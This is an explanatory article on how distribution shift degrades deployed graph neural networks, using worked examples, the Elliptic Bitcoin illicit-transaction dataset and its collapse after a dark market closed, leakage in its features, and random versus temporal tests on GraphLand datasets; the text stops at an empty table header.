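# Distribution shift as a cause of failure in deployed graph neural networks

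## How a graph neural network predicts, and what can change after training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments or atoms linked by bonds in a molecule. It predicts a property of each item from the item's own attributes and those of the items connected to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields, including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic, fraud detection, materials science and climate modelling, and describes GNNs as the default choice for data with relational structure.

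A GNN's predictions are reliable only while the graph it is used on resembles the graph it was trained on, and real graphs keep changing. *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples: new users join a social network, market trends and economic policies change the relations between stocks and institutions, mutations alter which proteins interact, and cities build roads. Accuracy can then collapse even though the model scored well before release, because that test used data much like the training data. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Because of how they compute, GNNs are vulnerable to some forms of shift that do not arise for a model that judges each case alone.

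### Nodes, links, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes (things such as accounts) and links (the connections between them). Each node has features, a list of numbers such as an account's age and its count of failed log-ins. Some nodes also have a label, which is the correct answer, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions for labelled nodes come close to their labels. The training graph supplies those examples, and the deployment graph is the one people apply the model to after release.

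Tasks come in three kinds. In a node task, the model predicts something about a single node. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), a collection of industrial datasets, includes one for finding users of a review service who post fraudulent reviews and another for predicting the average traffic speed on a stretch of road. In a link task, the model predicts something about a pair of nodes, such as whether two members of a social network know each other, so that the network can suggest friends. In a graph task, the model gives one answer for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a quantity is called regression.

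### One round of message passing, by hand

Most GNNs work by message passing. Every node starts with a representation equal to its features, and each round replaces that representation with a combination of the node's own and its neighbours'. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced a widely used family of models called GraphSAGE, and one of its variants takes the plain average:

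$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left( W^{(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(k)} \right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, so the fraction and the sum together give the mean over the node and its neighbours. $W^{(k)}$ is a table of weights, set during training and shared by all nodes. $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A mean works for any number of neighbours in any order. A sum or a maximum does too, but the choice matters when the number of neighbours changes. GraphSAGE's other variants keep a node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours, and on large graphs the method samples neighbours at random to reduce computation.

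Take five accounts, A to E, where A has paid B, B has paid C, C has paid D and D has paid E. Let each payment count as a link in both directions. The only feature is the number of failed log-ins in the past week: 15 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 6 for D and 4 for E. To keep the arithmetic visible, set the weight to 1. No number is negative, so $\sigma$ changes nothing, and one round is just an average:

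- A: (15 + 1) / 2 = 8
- B: (15 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 6
- C: (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3
- D: (2 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4
- E: (6 + 4) / 2 = 5

A second round averages these new numbers in the same way and gives 7 for A, 5.67 for B, 4.33 for C, 4 for D and 4.5 for E. If the last step of the model flags every account above 4.8, it flags A and B. B had the fewest failed log-ins of the five, and is flagged because of the accounts it is connected to. If fraudsters do tend to pay each other, using these connections makes a GNN better than a model that scores each account separately.

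Predicting a property of a whole graph takes one more step. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which described at least eight earlier models in a single framework, calls this step the readout. The readout function combines the final representations of all nodes into one vector for the graph, and the order of the nodes doesn't affect the result.

### What one new link can change

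Suppose that after release A makes a payment to C. No account's failed log-ins change, and the weights stay as they were.

| Account | Failed log-ins | Round 1 before | Round 2 before | Round 1 after | Round 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4.33 | 6 | 5.5 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

In the first round only A and C change, since only they have a new neighbour. In the second round their changed numbers enter the averages of B and D. The model now flags C and D, although D took no part in the payment. E stays at 4.5, but a third round would have changed it too.

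Naman, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *RIPPLE++* that in a model with L rounds, a change to the graph travels at most L links. If messages run only along the direction of each link, fewer nodes change. In their five-node example with two rounds, adding a link from C to A changes the results for A and the two nodes A points to, but not for C or the remaining node. In practice, the share of nodes affected depends on how dense the graph is. With three rounds, a single update affected 0.06% of the nodes in a citation network of 169,000 papers with an average of about 7 links each. In a network of 2.5 million products with about 50 links each, it affected 0.7%, or about 17,000 products.

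Textbook statistics assumes that examples are independent draws from one source. Emails in a spam filter roughly fit this assumption, because changing one email doesn't affect how the filter classifies another. Accounts in a payment graph do not fit it, because the input for each account includes data from nearby accounts. Labelled nodes that are close together also share much of their input, so a thousand of them may carry less information than a thousand separate cases. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) restores something like separate examples by dividing the graph into ego-graphs, one per node, each containing the node and everything within L links of it. Each ego-graph is then an input, and the node's label is the output. This assumes that nothing outside the ego-graph is relevant to the label, which would be false for a fraud ring with a long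 chain of go-betweens.

### Covariate, concept and label shift

Let G be the input (the features and links together) and Y the label. The joint distribution P(G, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for nodes, links and whole graphs. The three standard kinds of shift come from factoring the joint distribution in two ways, as P(G) × P(Y | G) and as P(Y) × P(G | Y).

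Covariate shift is a change in P(G) while P(Y | G) stays the same. Suppose a bank trains a model on salaried customers and then opens accounts for students, who have low balances and few payments. Any given pattern of activity is as suspicious as before, but the model is now applied to patterns that were rare or absent in its training data. Covariate shift can also happen when the graph itself doesn't change, if the labelled nodes come from one region of it and the nodes to predict come from another. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) calls this structural covariate shift.

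In concept shift, P(Y | G) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, if a regulator bans payments to a certain kind of exchange, a pattern that was legal last month becomes illicit. Collecting more data from before the ban does not help, because the labels for those payments are now wrong. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) ranks concept shift as the hardest of the three.

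Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each class, while P(G | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Suppose 80% of fraudulent accounts and 10% of honest ones show some pattern. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, an account with the pattern is fraudulent with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If only 2% of accounts in deployment are fraudulent, that probability falls to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. A model that learned the 89% figure in training will still predict it in deployment, so most of the accounts it flags for this pattern will be honest.

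That example also shows that the categories overlap, since label shift has changed P(Y | G) as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them by the direction of causation. In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so it is natural to start from P(Y) and describe the change as label shift, which they call prior probability shift. In credit-card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural description. Graph researchers do not always treat fraud this way. In *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024) include financial fraud among their motivating cases and model features and links as depending on the labels.

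Shifts of only one type are rare. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) deliberately built covariate and concept shifts for their benchmark, *GOOD*, and found that they could not create a concept shift without some covariate shift. According to *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023), either shift can be properly isolated only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones. The three names are best used to describe what mostly changed in a given case.

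### Changes in features, links and size

Shifts also differ in which part of the graph changes. If the bank in the worked example installs a clumsy new log-in page and failed log-ins double for honest customers and fraudsters alike, every number in the calculation doubles. The lowest final score, which was 4 before the payment from A to C, becomes 8, and the model flags all five accounts. This is feature shift, which Liu and colleagues define as a change in the features typical of each class.

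Structure shift is a change in the pattern of links. Fraudsters who used to pay each other might begin to route money through honest shops, so that most of a fraudulent account's neighbours are honest. This lowers homophily, the share of links that join nodes of the same class, and that alone can make a GNN less accurate, even if no features change. Liu and colleagues divide structure shift into label shift and a change in how nodes of given classes link to each other. They illustrate the second kind with the Large Hadron Collider, where a model must decide whether a particle comes from the collision under study or from another that happened around the same time. Each particle is linked to those nearby. When the number of other collisions changes, so does the mix of neighbours around every particle. A particle with one neighbour of each sort may come from the main collision in one setting,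 while a particle with the same mix of neighbours may come from a different collision in another setting. This is a concept shift for a model that relies on the neighbourhood, even though the physics is the same.

The third thing that can change is graph size, which *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists as a separate covariate shift. Suppose a chemist trains a model on molecules of about 20 atoms and applies it to molecules of 60. If the readout adds up the atoms' representations, and each is around 2, the total rises from about 40 to about 120, a value that never occurred in training. An average would stay around 2, but it would hide the number of atoms, which may itself affect the answer.

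In real use, several kinds of shift often occur at once. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that features, labels and links tend to change together over time.

### Splits and settings

Before release, developers hold back part of the labelled data to test the model. A random split chooses that part by chance, so the test data resemble the training data. A temporal split tests on the latest data, which is closer to most uses because the labelled examples are usually older than the data the model will work on. Developers can also split the data by other properties. For example, Gui and colleagues order molecules by size or by scaffold (the structural core of the molecule), and train and test on different groups.

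Splitting graph data into training and test sets also involves choosing whether the test nodes take part in training without their labels. In the transductive setting, the whole graph is present during training and only the test labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their links are absent until the test. Suppose accounts A to E opened in that order and a temporal split trains on A, B and C. Transductive training computes C's first-round number as (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3, because the average includes D's six failed log-ins. Inductive training leaves D out, so C's number is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

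The right test depends on how the model will be used. A transductive test suits a bank that has checked some of its existing accounts and wants predictions for the rest. If the bank instead wants to score accounts that haven't been opened yet, a transductive test would give the model information it won't have in use, which is called leakage.

A GNN can be used inductively, on nodes it did not see in training, because it learns a rule for combining features. Hamilton and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that fitted a separate vector to every node and so had no vector for a node added later. A GNN can compute a prediction for any new node with the right features, but that prediction may not be accurate.

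### Four measures of accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one class is rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 accounts are fraudulent and a model flags 30 accounts, 15 of them correctly, it raises 15 false alarms and misses 5 fraudulent accounts. With 20 mistakes, it is 98% accurate, the same as a model that never flags any account.

F1 avoids this by combining precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent (15 of 30, or 0.5), with recall, the share of fraudulent accounts that the model flags (15 of 20, or 0.75). It is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6, and the model that flags nobody gets 0. However, F1 depends on how common the rare class is. If the number of fraudulent accounts falls from 20 to 4 in 1,000, and the model still catches three quarters of them and wrongly flags the same fraction of legitimate accounts, it catches 3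 and raises about 15 false alarms. Its F1 falls to about 0.27, even though it is no worse at telling the two classes apart.

F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging an account, but average precision does not. To compute average precision, one ranks all accounts from most to least suspicious, takes the precision at the position of each fraudulent account, and averages those values. If the fraudulent accounts come first and third in a list, the precisions are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking has an average precision of about the share of positives in the data, or 0.02 if 2% of accounts are fraudulent, so results have to be compared with that baseline. The baseline can differ between splits of the same dataset. In GraphLand's task of finding fraudulent websites, a model that gives every site the same score has an average precision of 0.66 out of 100 on the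 random split and 0.15 on the temporal one, because fraudulent sites are rarer among the later sites.

When a model predicts a quantity, its mean absolute error is the average size of its errors, in the units of that quantity. If it predicts 10, 20 and 30 minutes for journeys that take 12, 19 and 36, the errors are 2, 1 and 6 minutes, so the mean absolute error is 3 minutes.

R squared compares a model with a constant guess. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's summed squared errors to the summed squared errors from always guessing the average of the test data. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the test average scores 0. The journey predictions above score about 0.87. Scores below 0 are common under shift, because only the average of the training data is available before release. When Bazhenov and colleagues predict how many views users of the streaming service Twitch receive,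 the best constant from the training data scores 0 on the random split and −0.22 on the temporal split. For a constant guess, the shortfall below 0 equals the squared distance between the guess and the test average, divided by the variance of the test data. The square root of 0.22 is 0.47, so the constant that fitted the earlier users misses the average for the later ones by almost half a standard deviation.

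## Detecting illicit Bitcoin payments after a dark market closed

Criminals often hide the source of money by passing it through a chain of accounts, so a payment network is a natural place to use a GNN. Bitcoin is convenient for research because anyone can read every payment on its public ledger, though not the name of the person who made it. In 2019 Elliptic, a company that investigates cryptocurrency crime, released a labelled sample of the ledger, which has become a standard test for models that look for illicit payments. Partway through the period the sample covers, an online market for illegal goods closed. From then on, models trained on earlier payments missed almost every illicit payment.

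### The data and the first results

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic dataset. Its 203,769 nodes are transactions rather than accounts, and its 234,355 links show money moving from one transaction to the next. The company Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions illicit and 42,019 licit, based on the sender. Illicit senders include scams, ransomware gangs and Ponzi schemes, and licit senders include exchanges and miners. The remaining 77% have no label.

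Each transaction has 166 features. The 94 "local" ones include the fee and the number of inputs and outputs. The other 72 summarise the same kind of information for the transactions directly before and after it, so they already contain much of the information that one round of message passing would gather.

The data cover 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Each step contains connected transactions that appeared within three hours of each other, and no links connect different steps. Weber and colleagues trained on steps 1 to 34 and tested on steps 35 to 49. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, later matched every transaction to the public ledger and dated the steps from 1 January 2016 to 2 October 2017.

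Weber and colleagues compared GNNs with baseline models that received each transaction's features but not its links. The best baseline, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.788 on the illicit class, with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.670. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a GNN that takes a weighted average over neighbours in each round, reached 0.628. Adding a skip connection, which passes each transaction's own features directly to the output alongside the averaged ones, raised the GCN's F1 to 0.705.

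Information about neighbours helped the winning forest too. Its F1 fell to 0.694 without the 72 neighbour features, which gave it that information without message passing.

### The collapse at step 43

These scores pool all 15 test steps. When Weber and colleagues plotted F1 for each step, every model did badly from step 43 onwards, after what they describe as the sudden closure of a dark market, which they do not name. The steps are about 13 days apart, which puts step 43 around the middle of July 2017. They also retrained a random forest after every test step, assuming the correct labels for that step had become available, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions.

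The size of the failure is clearer in counts. Elmougy and Liu (2023), in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network for Financial Forensics*, ran five feature-only models on the same split and listed which illicit transactions each one caught. Adding up their figures before and after the closure gives:

| Illicit transactions | Steps 35–42 | Steps 43–49 |
|---|---|---|
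| Total listed | 887 | 168 |
| The random forest caught | 760 (86%) | 2 (1%) |
| All five models missed | 95 (11%) | 148 (88%) |

The list omits 28 transactions that less common combinations of models caught, so the totals are slightly low. Because only 16% of the illicit transactions in the list come after the closure, the forest catches 72% over the whole test period. Anyone who saw only that pooled score would think the detector was working, even though it was catching almost none by the end.

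### A second comparison of forests and GNNs

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, repeated the comparison with a strictly inductive design. Each GNN trained only on the graph of steps 1 to 34 and received the later transactions and links at test time. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over ten runs with different random starting points, next to those from 2019. The plain neural network uses only transaction features.

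| Model | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| GCN with skip connection | 0.705 | – |
| GraphSAGE | – | 0.689 |
| Graph attention network | – | 0.610 |
| Plain neural network | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| GCN | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| Logistic regression | 0.481 | 0.53 |

Weber and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that a random forest beat GNNs on these data, so Maganti's similar result is better read as a confirmation of theirs. Maganti instead presents it as the reversal of a consensus that GNNs do better. Maganti also gives the 2019 forest score as 0.64 rather than 0.788, and describes the 2019 GCN training as transductive, although Weber and colleagues state that it was inductive.

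Maganti trained each neural network until its F1 on the test period stopped improving. This method is flawed because it uses the test labels to decide when to stop training, which tends to raise the networks' scores. The forest had no such help and still scored 0.13 higher, which makes its lead more convincing.

Two other experiments in the paper are much less reliable. In the first, GraphSAGE scored 0.294 with transductive training and 0.689 with inductive training. Maganti attributes the difference to links that carried information from test transactions into training. That cannot happen in these data, because no links cross time steps. Li and Laux (2026) state this formally in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*, and Maganti describes the graph the same way. A transaction in step 20 receives messages only from step 20, however many rounds of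 message passing there are.

Test data could affect training in one other way, through batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using their average and spread over all the nodes present. In transductive training, those nodes include the test transactions. Maganti mentions this possibility but did not run the experiment without batch normalisation, so the cause of the gap is unknown. It could also be an unnoticed difference between the two set-ups.

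The other experiment tests whether the real links help at all. GraphSAGE reached an F1 of 0.290 with the real links, 0.380 when Maganti replaced them with the same number of random ones, and 0.316 with no links. Maganti concludes that the real links do harm. Misleading neighbours can hurt a GNN, as later sections explain, but the model in this experiment was badly trained, and the result may not hold for a good one. With the real links it had a precision of 0.18, so more than four in five of its alarms were false, and its F1 was less than half the 0.689 that the same architecture reached in the main comparison.

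In a better test of the links, Maganti trained two versions of GraphSAGE, identical except that one received no links, and gave a random forest the representations that each had learned. The links raised the forest's F1 by 0.035 when it had only those representations, and by 0.018 when it also had the original features. The links therefore seem to help a little, but adding either set of representations to the original features lowered the forest's F1 from 0.823 to 0.699 or less.

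### Label shift or a change in the payments

Maganti attributes the collapse after step 42 to label shift. The illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.6% in training to 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46. On this account, illicit payments became rare but looked much the same as before, and the model failed because its threshold suited the old share.

Label shift did occur. According to *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), the illicit share fell from 14.3% in early steps to 5.3% in later ones, and the best threshold for flagging a transaction depends on that share. A lower share also reduces F1 by itself, as in the earlier example where fraudulent accounts fell from 20 to 4.

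But label shift alone cannot explain what happened to recall, because it leaves P(G | Y) unchanged. If f(G) is 1 when the model flags input G and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_G P(G \mid \text{illicit}) \, f(G)$$

The share of illicit transactions does not appear in this formula. If label shift were the only change, a model with a fixed threshold would keep catching the same fraction of illicit transactions, no matter how rare they became. Its precision would fall while the share was low and recover when the share rose again.

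The illicit share recovered to 7.6% at step 48 and 11.8% at step 49, the latter almost exactly the training figure. If only the share had changed, a model should have worked about as well at step 49 as at step 35, where the illicit share was 13.6% and Maganti's GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.784. But at step 49 its F1 was 0.027 and it caught 4% of illicit transactions.

The step-by-step scores need some caution because they do not fit the main result. Weighting the recall at each step by Elmougy and Liu's counts gives an overall recall of at most about 0.56, but the GraphSAGE model that scored 0.689 had a recall of 0.67, so the step-by-step scores must come from a weaker version of the model. Some also look wrong. For step 46, Maganti counts three illicit transactions and gives an average recall of 0.013, but with three transactions and ten runs, the lowest possible average above zero is 0.033.

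The argument does not depend on those scores. Elmougy and Liu list 55 illicit transactions at step 49. Their random forest, a much stronger model, caught none of them, and logistic regression caught two. The forest would have caught about 47 at the detection rate it achieved in steps 35 to 42.

The 11.8% share also needs checking, because it comes from a table with errors. Maganti's counts of labelled transactions add up to 14,650, but the test period has 16,670. The table also has 112 illicit transactions at step 49, more than Elmougy and Liu's list allows. But the percentages seem to be right. Dividing Elmougy and Liu's illicit count for each step by Maganti's percentage for that step gives a total of about 16,300 labelled transactions, and the 28 illicit transactions missing from their list would account for most of the shortfall from 16,670.

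Two more of Maganti's own measurements count against the threshold explanation. If only the threshold were wrong, the model would still rank illicit transactions above licit ones. In steps 43 to 49, GraphSAGE's average precision was 0.031. Maganti puts the average illicit share in those steps at 3.3%, so a random ranking would score about 0.033. Even with the best possible threshold for that period, F1 was 0.068, while flagging every transaction would give about 0.064.

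Maganti argues that illicit transactions still looked the same, mainly because the features as a whole barely changed. The distance between each test step's features and the training features stayed within a narrow range, with no jump at step 43. But most labelled transactions are licit (more than 99% at step 46), so the illicit ones could change completely with little effect on a measure that covers all transactions.

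The illicit payments must therefore have changed. Among the labelled transactions that the forest did not flag, about 1.5% were illicit in steps 35 to 42 and about 12% were illicit at step 49. For someone relying on the forest, this is concept shift in practice, because the lack of a flag had become a much weaker sign that a transaction was honest. The scores do not show whether patterns that used to be honest had become criminal or whether criminals had adopted patterns absent from the training data. A market's closure could cause either, since its sellers and customers have to move their money some other way.

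Maganti also links the fall in illicit payments to stricter exchanges and a falling Bitcoin price in 2018 and early 2019. The data end in October 2017, so those events came too late to explain the fall.

Retraining is the usual remedy, but it had little chance of working with these data. Steps 43 to 48 contain only 113 of the listed illicit transactions, compared with 3,462 in the original training steps, so a forest retrained on everything before step 49 would still learn mostly from the old kind of payment. Each step also covers less than three hours, so its illicit transactions may come from only a few operations. These limits may explain why the retrained forest failed, so its failure does not prove that the new payments were impossible to learn.

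### Features that contained the future

Elliptic did not publish the meaning of its features. Šafář and colleagues worked out what 91 of the 94 local features and 60 of the 72 neighbour features mean by matching the numbers to the public ledger. Only the first 21 local features describe the transaction itself. The rest summarise the Bitcoin addresses that sent or received the money, including how much each had received and spent in total, how many transactions it had taken part in and how long it had been active.

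Elliptic computed those totals once, as of block 575,059 of the ledger, for every transaction in the dataset. The last test transaction is in block 487,975, about nineteen months earlier at the rate blocks appeared during the data period. Suppose an address makes its first payment in January 2016 and 5,000 more by 2019. A detector running in January 2016 would have a record of only one payment from that address, but the Elliptic data count 5,001, so information from the future leaks into the features.

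The same features also let a model do well by recognising addresses it has already seen, which is much easier than detecting a new criminal. Elliptic labels a transaction by who controls the sending addresses, and some of these addresses appear in both the training and test steps, with the same totals and usually the same label.

Šafář and colleagues found a third leak, which matters much less. Elliptic rescaled each feature using the average and spread of the whole dataset, including the test steps. This barely affects a random forest, because its splits depend on the order of the values, which rescaling does not change. When Maganti repeated the rescaling with training steps only, the forest's F1 changed by 0.003. Maganti's strictly inductive design does not remove the other two leaks, because it uses the original features.

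Elliptic's sampling of the ledger also affects the comparison between forests and GNNs. Each step contains only some of the transactions around a payment, so many payments appear to have only some of their sources of money, or none. The 72 neighbour features, however, come from all the neighbours in the full ledger, so they contain more complete information than a GNN can collect through the released links. A GNN running on the whole ledger might do better against a forest than it does here.

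Šafář and colleagues did not retrain any models, so the effect of the leaks on the transaction scores is unknown. They released a tool that computes the address totals as of the date of each payment, which would make it possible to measure the effect. The leaks are unlikely to explain the collapse. Later addresses had less time to build up their totals before block 575,059, but this would make the features drift gradually rather than drop suddenly at one step. Leaked information about the future should also help a model, yet the models failed.

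### The address data and its misleading score

Elmougy and Liu also created Elliptic++, which adds the 822,942 Bitcoin addresses that took part in the transactions. Of these, 265,354 are labeled, 14,266 of them as illicit. An address counts as illicit if it is linked to any illicit transaction. Their random forest reached an F1 of 0.845 on addresses, higher than on transactions.

*Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) found that this score did not come from a test on later data. Elmougy and Liu describe a split by time step, but Liang and colleagues reproduced the score by training on the first 70% of the rows in the file and testing on the rest. The rows are not in date order, so addresses from the same weeks appear in both sets.

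They then changed one thing at a time. First, they trained on addresses that first appeared in steps 1 to 34 and tested on those that first appeared later. Next, they recomputed the features so that each training address included only transactions up to the end of step 34. The F1 scores were:

| Test | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Split by position, released features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
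| Temporal split, released features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Temporal split, recomputed features | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The temporal split caused the whole fall. Recomputing the features changed them for only 1.45% of training addresses, because Elliptic++ derives address features from the transactions in the sample and most addresses were active only briefly. The forest's gain from 0.257 to 0.291 is within the variation between runs. The illicit share of labelled addresses was 5.4% in the training period and 5.3% in the test period, so label shift did not cause the fall either.

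The forest may have scored so well before because its features include the first and last block in which an address was active, which effectively give the address a date. With a split by position, a forest can learn that addresses from a certain three-hour snapshot are mostly illicit and then be tested on more addresses from the same snapshot. That pattern does not help it classify addresses from a new snapshot. Liang and colleagues give a similar explanation in general terms, but they did not test the block features separately.

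These results do not mean that the transaction score of 0.788 should also fall to about 0.29, because the transaction studies already used a temporal split and so avoided this mistake. The test periods also differ. In Elmougy and Liu's counts, about 43% of the illicit test addresses that were active in only one step come after the market closed, compared with 16% of the illicit transactions, so the closure affects the address score more. The closure cannot be the only reason for the low address score, though. With recomputed features, the forest caught 23% of illicit test addresses, so even if it missed every one after the closure, it caught only about 40% of those before it.

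The old score is still in use. In October 2026, Li and Laux reported that adding measures of each address's position in the network raised F1 to 0.887 with XGBoost, another model made of decision trees. They say they trained on steps 1 to 34. But their four baseline scores, including 0.845 for the forest, match Elmougy and Liu's to three decimal places, and Liang and colleagues obtained only 0.257 on the same features with a temporal split. The 0.887 is therefore weak evidence that the new measures would help find later criminals.

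### Which results still hold

For transactions, the scores between 0.6 and 0.8 probably overestimate real performance, by an amount these studies did not measure. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks. The forest beat the GNNs in both comparisons, but every model had access to the leaking address totals, and a forest may be better at exploiting them. On the address data, its large lead over logistic regression disappeared when the test used later addresses. The failure after step 43 is much better established, since it appears in three studies and in models with and without links.

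A company using such a detector in 2017 would have struggled to notice the failure. The number of alarms would have dropped after the market closed, but so did the number of illicit payments, so the company could have taken the drop as good news. Maganti's measurements indicate that comparing the features of all payments with the training data would have shown nothing unusual. The reliable way to detect the failure would have been for investigators to check a random sample of unflagged payments for illicit ones. At step 49, a sample of 50 labelled payments would have contained about six illicit ones on average.

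An ordinary temporal test before release would not have revealed the problem either. If the company had trained on steps 1 to 34 and tested on steps 35 to 42, the forest would have caught 86% of the illicit transactions. A more demanding test would leave out every payment connected to one illicit service, train on the rest and check whether the model could find the omitted payments. Repeating this for each service would show how much the detector relies on having seen the same criminals in training. Šafář and colleagues recommend a related rule, that no address should appear in both training and test data. Outside researchers cannot run the service-by-service test on the Elliptic data because the company did not release the names of the services behind its labels.

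## Web, social and shopping networks: random tests against tests on later data

The Bitcoin data cover one network and one sudden event. Gradual change is more common for companies that use GNNs, as new users, products and websites join a network. GraphLand, the collection of industrial datasets from which earlier examples came, can be used to measure how much that change lowers performance. Bazhenov and colleagues took its 14 datasets from Yandex's search engine and map service and from other sources, such as purchases at H&M and the social networks Pokec and Twitch.

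### One model, three tests

Ten of the 14 datasets include the dates needed to tell older nodes from newer ones. For these, Bazhenov and colleagues tested every model in three ways. The first uses a random split, with half of the nodes for training, a quarter for tuning the model's settings and a quarter for the test. The second uses a temporal split with the same proportions, training on the oldest half and testing on the newest quarter. Both are transductive. The third is inductive. It keeps the temporal split but removes the newer nodes and their links from the graph during training.

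The table gives scores for a graph transformer, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. One row shows a GCN for comparison. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over five or ten runs.

| Task | Measure | Random | Temporal | Temporal, newer nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of a Pokec user | Accuracy | 50.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Category of an H&M product | Accuracy | 79.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
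| Topic of a website | Accuracy | 50.6 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Banned workers on Toloka | Average precision | 60.3 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Users who make explicit art | Average precision | 49.3 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| Fraudulent websites | Average precision | 19.7 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Fraudulent websites (GCN) | Average precision | 15.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Price of an H&M product | R squared | 80.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Views of a Twitch user | R squared | 75.6 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
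| Views of an artist | R squared | 59.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Click rate on Avazu's adverts | R squared | 34.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

The graph transformer did worse on later nodes in nine of the ten tasks. Hiding those nodes during training lowered its score further in eight, though by very different amounts.

Of the two temporal columns, the middle one represents a company that retrains on the current graph, even without new labels, and the last represents one that trains once and then scores newcomers. The 7.9-point difference between them on Pokec is a rough estimate of how much retraining on the updated graph helps when no new labels are available. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend frequent retraining for this reason.

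The drop is largest on Pokec, probably because predictions there depend most on links. Friends on Pokec mostly live in the same region, while the features record things like how much of a profile the user has filled in. A model that uses only the features reaches 5.1% on the random split, little better than the 3.8% from always guessing the most common region. The GNN has to recognise a region from the combined profiles of a user's friends and their friends. In a random split, a test user's friends are often training users, so the model has trained on labels from that part of the network. A user who joined late may have mostly late-joining friends, whose labels were not in the training data. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it separately.

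Hiding the newer nodes also changes the number of neighbours. If friendships were spread evenly, a training graph with half the users would contain a quarter of the links, and each user would have about half their friends. The model would then learn from users with about 14 friends and make predictions for users with about 27.

The gap between the random and temporal columns reflects both the shift and the difference in test nodes, since later nodes can be easier or harder to predict. On the artist-views task, a model that uses only the features improved from 36.4 on the random split to 42.9 on the temporal one, so the later artists must have been easier to predict from their own profiles. Something similar may have happened with the Avazu adverts, where the graph transformer improved by 3.9 points. The second and third settings share test nodes, so comparing them is cleaner.

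Hiding the newer nodes doesn't always reduce performance. When they were hidden, GraphSAGE's average precision at finding banned workers rose from 17.1 to 30.9, though its results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. Maganti found a similar, unexplained gain on the Bitcoin data.

### How much of the fall comes from rarer fraud

Three of the tasks use average precision, which falls when positives become rarer even if the model ranks cases as well as before. The share of positives fell from 0.66% to 0.15% for fraudulent websites, from 21.8% to 8.6% for banned workers, and from 10.0% to 7.8% for users who make explicit art.

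It is possible to work out how far this alone could push a score down. Suppose that at some point in the ranked list the precision is p, so there are p / (1 − p) true positives for every false one. If the ratio of positives to negatives in the data is multiplied by k and the model ranks as well as before, that ratio is multiplied by k too. The new precision is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

For the websites, k is (0.0015 / 0.9985) / (0.0066 / 0.9934), or about 0.23. Applying the formula to the GCN's 0.156 gives 0.040. Average precision averages over many points in the list, and points with high precision lose a smaller fraction of it, so 0.040 is the lowest value that rarer fraud alone could cause. The table repeats this calculation for other models and tasks, with scores again out of 100.

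| Task and model | Random split | Lowest score from rarer positives alone | Temporal split |
|---|---|---|---|
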